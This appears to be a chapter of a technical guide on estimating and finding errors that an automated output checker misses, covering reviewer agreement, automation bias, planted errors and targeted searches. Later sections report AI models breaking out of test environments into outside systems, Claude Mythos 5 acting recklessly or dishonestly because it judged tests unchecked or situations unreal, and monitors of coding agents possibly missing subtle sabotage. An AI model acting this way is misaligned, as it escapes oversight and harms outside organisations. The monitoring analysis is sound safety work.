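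The two agreed on 72 conversations, or 90%. But because most conversations had no defect, they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this in the same way as CAPA does for pairs of models, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.61

The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83.

In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader caught a real defect that the other missed. If the eight defects that both readers reported were also real, the less observant reader missed six or seven out of 15. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a single reader's count as a minimum, including their own count of 23 defects in the batch of 100 conversations, which came from one analyst.

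Raw agreement between readers is almost useless when errors are very rare. If two readers each found three errors in 3,000 outputs, with none in common, they would still agree on 99.8% of the outputs.

The overlap between two readers' findings is more informative, because it gives an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them:

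total errors ≈ (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

Suppose A finds 4 real errors in the company's sample, B finds 3, and 2 of these errors are on both lists. Together they have found 5, and the formula gives a total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so they probably both missed one. This estimate is rough because the counts are so small, and it assumes that the readers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher.

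### Choosing how to label a sample

A second reader can either check the first reader's marks or read the whole sample again. These are the main options for 3,000 outputs:

| Method | Reading time | False marks | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 100 hours | Remain | Remain |
| One reader, then another who tries to refute every mark | 101–103 hours | Mostly removed | Remain |
| Two blind readers, then a third who rules on every mark | 202–206 hours | Mostly removed | Fewer remain |
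| One reader who sees an AI's opinion | About 100 hours | Depend on the AI | May increase |

A refuting reader adds so little work that every team should use one. Two blind readers take much more work, but they can greatly reduce misses. In the trial of abstract screening, single readers missed 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. The pairs' rate is close to the 2% expected if the two readers had missed studies independently. The evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect in image searches.

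The third person should rule on anything that either reader marked. Counting only what both found would increase the number of missed errors, and a majority vote can do the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Adding votes doesn't correct a mistake that the typical reader is more likely than not to make.

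A team with 100 hours could read 3,000 outputs once or 1,500 twice. If each reader catches 70% of errors independently, the team will find on average 4.2 of the 6 errors in the larger sample by reading it once, or 2.7 of the 3 in the smaller sample by reading it twice. Reading once is therefore better, provided the team knows the 70% figure and can correct for it. The team can estimate that figure by having two people read the outputs that scored just below the threshold, where errors are about ten times as common. A set of 1,500 such outputs would contain about 30 errors, though these may be easier to see than errors in outputs the checker scored low.

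### When an AI model helps the reader

Reading thousands of good outputs is dull, so a team may want to give its reviewers an AI assistant. The main risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in aviation and task monitoring found that people follow an automated system's wrong advice and also overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

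The checker's opinion is the worst one to show readers here, because the checker passed, never read or too weakly flagged every error in the sample. Its verdict would reassure readers about the outputs they need to question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The system was simulated, and its first ten ratings were all correct to build trust. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

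Showing people a model's suggestions can also inflate that model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 people tagged quotations from community discussions by theme. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when measured against tags from people working alone and 0.79 when measured against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions saved no time, but they made people more confident. Choosing themes is a matter of interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for experts judging clear errors.

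In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers looked for planted faults in programs, either alone or starting from a review by GPT-4. The AI reviews listed 42% of the faults on average, yet developers who started from them ended up with a median of 50%, the same as those working alone. Developers given a review added almost nothing to its list and mostly commented on the lines it had marked. According to the summary of this experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews led developers to more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious ones they found. An assistant related to the checker would probably list few of the real errors in unflagged outputs, so readers who followed it could do worse than they would alone. An unrelated model may share some of the checker's blind spots too.

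Even readers who notice that the AI is wrong may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check AI ratings of teaching videos and planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right.

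Other forms of help work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI model checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, and to 91.3% when they could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. The search results and quotations also stopped helping as people gained practice.

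A team measuring misses shouldn't copy the whole design, because it accepts the AI's labels on the other 1,638 sentences, including any the AI was confident about but got wrong. The team can still give readers the relevant source passages or cart data without adding an opinion.

The team can also delay the AI's opinion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a model's labels only after recording their own, and the model then identified some examples that people had overlooked. A reader of unflagged outputs could likewise record a verdict before seeing one from a model outside the checker's family. The team should save both the reader's first and final verdicts to see what the model added.

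### Hiding the checker's verdict and testing the readers

Readers should receive each output with the evidence needed to judge it, but without the checker's score or comments, or any sign of whether it was flagged. Mixing in some flagged outputs, as in the Illinois antitrust case, helps hide which ones were flagged and makes errors less rare. Adding 400 randomly chosen flagged outputs, about 80 of which contain errors, to the 3,000 unflagged ones would raise the share of errors from 0.2% to 2.5%. The team then separates the two groups before calculating anything.

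Planted errors can measure readers as well as checkers. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method of inserting known cases for routine quality checks. None of the radiologists in their study reported recognising an inserted case. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have caught one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score is too low need further training.

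Suppose the company adds 60 outputs with planted errors to its 3,000, which adds two hours of reading, and the reader catches 42. The reader's recall is then 70%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 80%. If the reader also finds 4 real errors that are confirmed on the second reading, the corrected count is 4 / 0.7 = 5.7. This implies about 1,890 misses and a checker recall of 51%, instead of the 60% calculated from the uncorrected labels. The team has to remove the planted outputs before counting errors and keep them from reaching customers or training data.

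Planting errors can also make readers more alert. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, volunteers searching for rare letters on a screen found more of them when the researchers added displays that always contained a target and pointed it out afterwards. But when there were two kinds of target and only one appeared in the added displays, volunteers did not get better at detecting the other. Planting only wrong prices may therefore help readers catch wrong prices but not other errors. Planting also has limits as a substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

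Epping and colleagues tested how often the examples used for feedback should contain what reviewers are looking for. People on a medical labelling platform labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells, and received feedback on a separate set of images with known answers. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. That is a good trade for a team with a refuting reader, who can remove the false alarms with little effort.

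Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, the pooled yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancers. The researchers used the known images to correct people's tendency to guess too low. With that correction, pooled probabilities missed only about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Readers of unflagged outputs could likewise estimate the probability that each one is wrong, and the refuting reader could check everything above 20%.

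Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as in tests of a checker, and especially here because the checker has already missed the real ones. If the reader catches 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the 4 confirmed errors imply 8 actual errors, and the checker's recall is 43%, not the 51% estimated from the planted errors. The best planted errors are copies of real errors that the checker missed and that complaints or earlier samples revealed, placed in outputs the reader hasn't seen.

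## Searching for errors too rare for a random sample

Suppose a blind spot covers one output in 100,000. In the running example, about ten such errors would go unflagged every month, and a random sample of 3,000 outputs would have only a 3% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, people would need to read about 260,000 outputs, which would take almost 8,700 hours. The company can ignore ten clumsy sentences a month, but not ten replies that overlook a customer's allergy.

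*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) describes the same problem for a filter that keeps adverts off web pages with hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the filter catches 95% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one that the filter missed.

A targeted search looks where someone has a reason to expect errors. It can find far more of them per hour than a random sample, but each kind of search has its own gaps:

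| Search for | Errors it can reach | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words or events in the logs | Those with a trace that someone can describe | Those that nobody thought of, or that leave no trace |
| Disagreement from a different model | Those that only the first checker overlooks | Those that both models accept |
| Unusual groups of outputs | Those concentrated in one topic or task | Those scattered across ordinary outputs |
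| Reports from users and staff | Those that someone notices and reports | Plausible errors, and harm to people outside the conversation |
| Later outcomes, such as refunds | Those with a recorded consequence | Those whose harm is slow or unrecorded |
| Relatives of a known miss | Repeats and close variants | Unrelated errors |

A text search might work well for the allergy errors. Suppose a search of customers' messages for "allergy", "intolerant" and similar words returns 2,000 unflagged outputs, including eight of the ten errors. People can read all 2,000 in 67 hours. The search has to cover the customers' messages because a reply that overlooks an allergy usually doesn't mention it. The search will still miss a customer who wrote "nuts make me ill".

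The company could instead have a second model read all the unflagged outputs, but a general search could easily raise more false alarms than two reviewers can read. Asking the model one narrow question, such as whether the reply accounts for a stated allergy, would probably produce fewer false alarms, but it would look for only one kind of error.

### Finding errors that a model is confident about

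Reviewing the outputs a model seems least sure of can miss errors caused by missing information. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts its errors when a question depends on a definition it hasn't seen. On 456 questions, the researchers measured how much ten answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash disagreed, how its votes were spread and how confident it said it was. Each measure scored about 0.62 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. For common words with a new meaning, the scores were between 0.46 and 0.56. Confidence became a good guide to errors only once the researchers supplied the definition. A checker that lacks a document may likewise give no sign that it needs one.

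In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues tried paying people to find confident errors. Workers submitted web addresses that they expected a filter to misjudge, and other people checked the pages. A worker earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, with the largest payments for errors about which the filter was most confident. The researchers compared the results with a sample drawn equally from each band of the filter's scores, which already finds more errors than a simple random sample:

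| Filter | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |

Of the errors that workers found, 25% were pages that the filter had passed with 100% confidence. The errors workers found had enough in common that a model trained on some of them could recognise others. The model did poorly on the errors from the sample, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error. None of the percentages is the filter's error rate, because workers chose which pages to submit and the sample was weighted towards some scores.

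At first, the paid workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had blocked, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had passed. The researchers then made the two kinds of error separate tasks. A company looking for misses should likewise pay only for misses, and have someone else confirm them.

People may also search better with a starting point. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then asks people to challenge those rules. For example, if a company's checker seems to pass every reply that quotes the refund policy, staff could look for replies that quote the policy but apply it wrongly.

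### Dividing the outputs into groups

A model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats may confidently call a white dog a cat. A check for low-confidence answers would miss this error, but white dogs look alike, so someone who finds one error can look for more among similar pictures. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a search procedure.

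The procedure first groups confident predictions by their features and confidence scores. A person checks one item from each group, and after that the next item comes from the group with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 × ln(*t*) / *n*)

where *t* is the number of items checked so far and *n* is the number checked in that group. The payoff is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, minus a small cost for checking. The second term gives groups with few checks another chance. The researchers' version also adjusts for groups that are running out of items.

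On the pictures, the procedure checked many white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were absent from the training data, and few white cats. It did better than checking random pictures or the ones the model was least sure about.

The rule needs changing when errors are rare. Suppose people have read 1,000 outputs. Ignoring the cost, a group with ten errors in 100 reads has a value of about 0.47, while a group with no errors in 50 reads has a value of 0.53 and gets the next read. This much exploration was practical for the researchers because they checked 20% of their candidates. For the company, 20% would be 198,000 outputs a month, so it would do better to read a few dozen from each group, then concentrate on any group where an error turns up.

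Grouping also works only if the groups are related to the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that no method can beat a blind search if the available features don't distinguish the errors. Grouping replies by topic would bring the allergy messages together, but it wouldn't gather replies that each contain one wrong digit.

Rare errors are easier to find in a sample drawn from tasks where they are more common. Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that its surroundings were simulated. They found this in about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in certain computer-use tasks. A random sample of 3,000 episodes would have a 53% chance of including at least one. But in a set of interactive computer and website tasks, the rate early in training was 0.65%. At that rate, 3,000 episodes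 would contain about 20. These rates exclude any episodes the classifiers missed.

The group that matters most may be one of the smallest. Anthropic sorted training episodes in which Mythos 5 argued its way around a constraint. In 42% of them, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check something. In only 0.5%, it reasoned that the situation wasn't real, which is the excuse it used during its break-in. A team that read only the largest groups would have missed those episodes.

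Software can form groups without a list of categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) has a model explain logged failures in words, then groups the explanations. According to the paper, there is no single correct grouping, and a model's explanations can be plausible but wrong. A team should therefore group its outputs in several ways, such as by topic, language, tool and file format, and read the outputs as well as the explanations.

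### Following a known miss

Once a team has found one miss, it can search for others like it. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used this approach to find gaps in eight language models' knowledge of Wikipedia. They began with questions about 40 random paragraphs. If a model got more than half of the questions about a paragraph wrong, that paragraph became a starting point, and the next questions came from paragraphs with similar meanings. They dropped starting points that led to few further errors.

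The models got 38% of these questions wrong on average, compared with 30% of those written by AutoBencher, an earlier method of writing difficult tests. The models are from the GPT-4o generation. Errors this common are also much easier to follow than errors that occur once in 100,000 outputs, and the study looked for a producer's errors rather than a checker's misses. But a company could use the same steps on its unflagged outputs if people confirmed each new miss before using it as a starting point.

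What counts as similar should depend on why the checker missed the error. If the checker passed an allergy error because it couldn't read an attached menu, the most useful outputs to review are others with attachments in the same file format, including those unrelated to allergies, which a search for similar wording would miss.

### Waiting for someone to notice

Some errors eventually become known without anyone searching for them. Attenberg and colleagues note that customers usually report card fraud when they see the charge, but a company may never hear about a hateful page that a filter passed. A company can look up the unflagged outputs that came before refunds, reopened complaints or reversed code changes. This can find errors that looked fine at the time, but only after the harm has occurred.

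People who read the output can also catch failures that automatic checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system. For some period during each failure, every automatic indicator looked normal. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures, and the software's unit tests caught almost none. In one case, a logging fault put an error page into the material a model was summarising. The model turned it into a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user.

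The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu acknowledges that the 70% covers only failures that someone eventually found. The system's only human operator was its owner, who knew what its output should look like, and ordinary customers would probably notice fewer failures.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own security tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in, so Anthropic might never have learned of the incidents if it had waited for complaints.

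In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to outside systems being compromised.

That month, staff also found the fourth incident, in the transcripts that the July search had missed. Those transcripts were apparently not among the 141,006, so staff would not have found the incident by reading the 141,006 more carefully.

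Anthropic then ran the two-stage search mentioned earlier on 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, evaluations unrelated to security and sub-agents. Among the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that few serious break-ins remain undiscovered in those records, provided that they left the expected signs. For the 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside, the evidence is mostly the reasoning that a model can hardly attack an outside system without an address appearing somewhere. Random sampling would add little, because finding no incidents in a sample of 3,000 would only show that at most 0.1% of these transcripts, or 472,000, contained one.

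The second stage is harder to assess. Claude could have accepted the same excuse that Anthropic's offline monitors accepted, but it found the Mythos 5 incident again. Finding all four known incidents is compatible with missing up to 53% of similar ones. The four also weren't a fair test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

The search provides little evidence about harm that doesn't involve the internet, such as an agent deleting files on an internal system. It also can't find incidents in records that Anthropic didn't search. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident that is not one of the four, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

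The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that doesn't search may therefore have no duty to report the incidents it misses.

### Estimating the total from two searches

The overlap method described earlier for two human readers also works for two searches of the same outputs. Suppose a text search finds 80 errors and a second model finds 50, 40 of which the text search also found. The estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. Together the two searches found 90 different errors, so about 10 remain.

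Now suppose there are another 100 errors that neither search can find. The true total is 200, but neither list changes, so the estimate is still 100. The 95% interval, about 90 to 110, doesn't include 200 because it accounts only for chance. Searching more with the same two methods would narrow the interval around 100, not move it toward 200.

The estimate can also be too high if the searches cover different areas. If the text search covers refunds and the second model focuses on allergies, they might share only 5 errors, and the formula would give a total of 800.

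Anthropic's searches show why the searches need to be independent. The July search found three incidents and the later one found four, including the same three, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents. But people who knew about all four designed the later search, so the agreement between the searches provides almost no evidence about whether there was a fifth.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in March 2026, when its monitor had been checking internal coding agents for five months and had covered tens of millions of their runs. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that might have escaped notice.

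Suppose the monitor had caught 600 real problems and employees had reported 20, all among the 600. The formula gives an estimated total of 600 × 20 / 20 = 600, which suggests that the monitor missed nothing. The reliability of this estimate depends first on the number of reports. The monitor's recall on problems of this kind could be as low as 86% with 20 reports, or 55% with 5.

Even 1,000 reports would not answer GovAI's objection that employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. If there were also 100 cases of subtle sabotage that neither the employees nor the monitor could recognise, the estimate would still be 600. OpenAI's comparison is therefore useful evidence about misbehaviour that employees notice, but very weak evidence about the rest. For example, searching system logs for unexplained changes to permissions would be a better second way to find cases than employee reports,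 because it doesn't rely on someone becoming suspicious.

### Estimating how many misses are of a new type

A team may also want to know whether it has seen most of the ways its checker fails. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next miss is of a new type = types seen exactly once / misses found

If the team has found 40 misses, and 10 types of error appear only once among them, the estimated chance that the next miss will be of a new type is 10 / 40, or 25%. The estimate comes from setting aside each miss in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 39. For 10 of them, it doesn't. So if a miss picked at random from the 40 had been found last, the chance that its type was new would have been 25%.

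The same figure estimates the share of all misses that belong to types the team hasn't seen. If the month has 1,980 misses, about 500 would be of unseen types. Those 500 could be one common type that the team was unlucky not to find, or hundreds of rare ones. The estimate is based on only 40 misses, so the true share could easily be 10% or 40%.

The misses used for the estimate must come from a random sample. If the team found its 40 misses by searching for allergies, the estimate would cover only what that search is likely to find next. At six misses per 3,000 outputs, the team would have to read about 20,000 outputs to find 40 misses, which would take about 670 hours. It would probably have to combine several months of samples, and the pipeline may change in that time.

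The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type. If it treats wrong prices for coffee and for tea as separate types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures in language models, found more clusters of failures in models with higher error rates (correlation 0.86). The team will therefore probably need a larger sample to see most types of error from a producer that makes more errors.

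A low estimate doesn't rule out a rare but serious blind spot. The ten allergy errors would be only about 0.5% of the month's misses, so a random sample of 40 misses would have about an 18% chance of including any of them.

### What to do after finding a miss

The team should first search past outputs for the same error, because other customers may need a correction. It should then trace how the error got through the pipeline and repair every stage that would have let it through. If the repair will take time, a narrow extra check can help in the meantime. For example, Anthropic is running an additional classifier on internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like the break-ins, while it works on making its offline monitoring harder to mislead.

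The team should also turn the miss into a test case, so that they notice if the fault comes back. Wu reviewed 15 of the assistant's failures and found that the system's automated rules had prevented none. Once the rules covered those failures, they blocked 87% from recurring. This evidence comes from one system, but it is a good reason to expect new tests to catch repeated faults more reliably than unfamiliar ones.

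One test case may be too narrow, since the same fault can appear elsewhere in another form. In Wu's system, faults that received only a single repair tended to recur within days. Repairs lasted longer when Wu turned them into general rules and had software check the whole system for violations. After discovering that 67 checks had been running on empty text for months, Wu also broke the system on purpose to confirm that each check worked.

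The team needs a fresh random sample to estimate how many errors remain, because a targeted search doesn't measure the overall error rate. Suppose the team pooled the eight allergy errors from 2,000 searched outputs with the six errors from its random sample of 3,000. The estimate would rise from 1,980 misses to about 2,770, only because the search covered outputs where errors were more common. The team can still count the eight errors, since it read everything the search returned, but it should add them to a separate estimate for the other 988,000 outputs.

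The fresh sample won't show whether the allergy repair worked, because even before the repair, a sample of 3,000 had a 97% chance of containing none of those errors. To test the repair, the team should rerun the known allergy errors through the pipeline, along with some correct replies to customers with allergies, and then repeat the text search on the next month's outputs.
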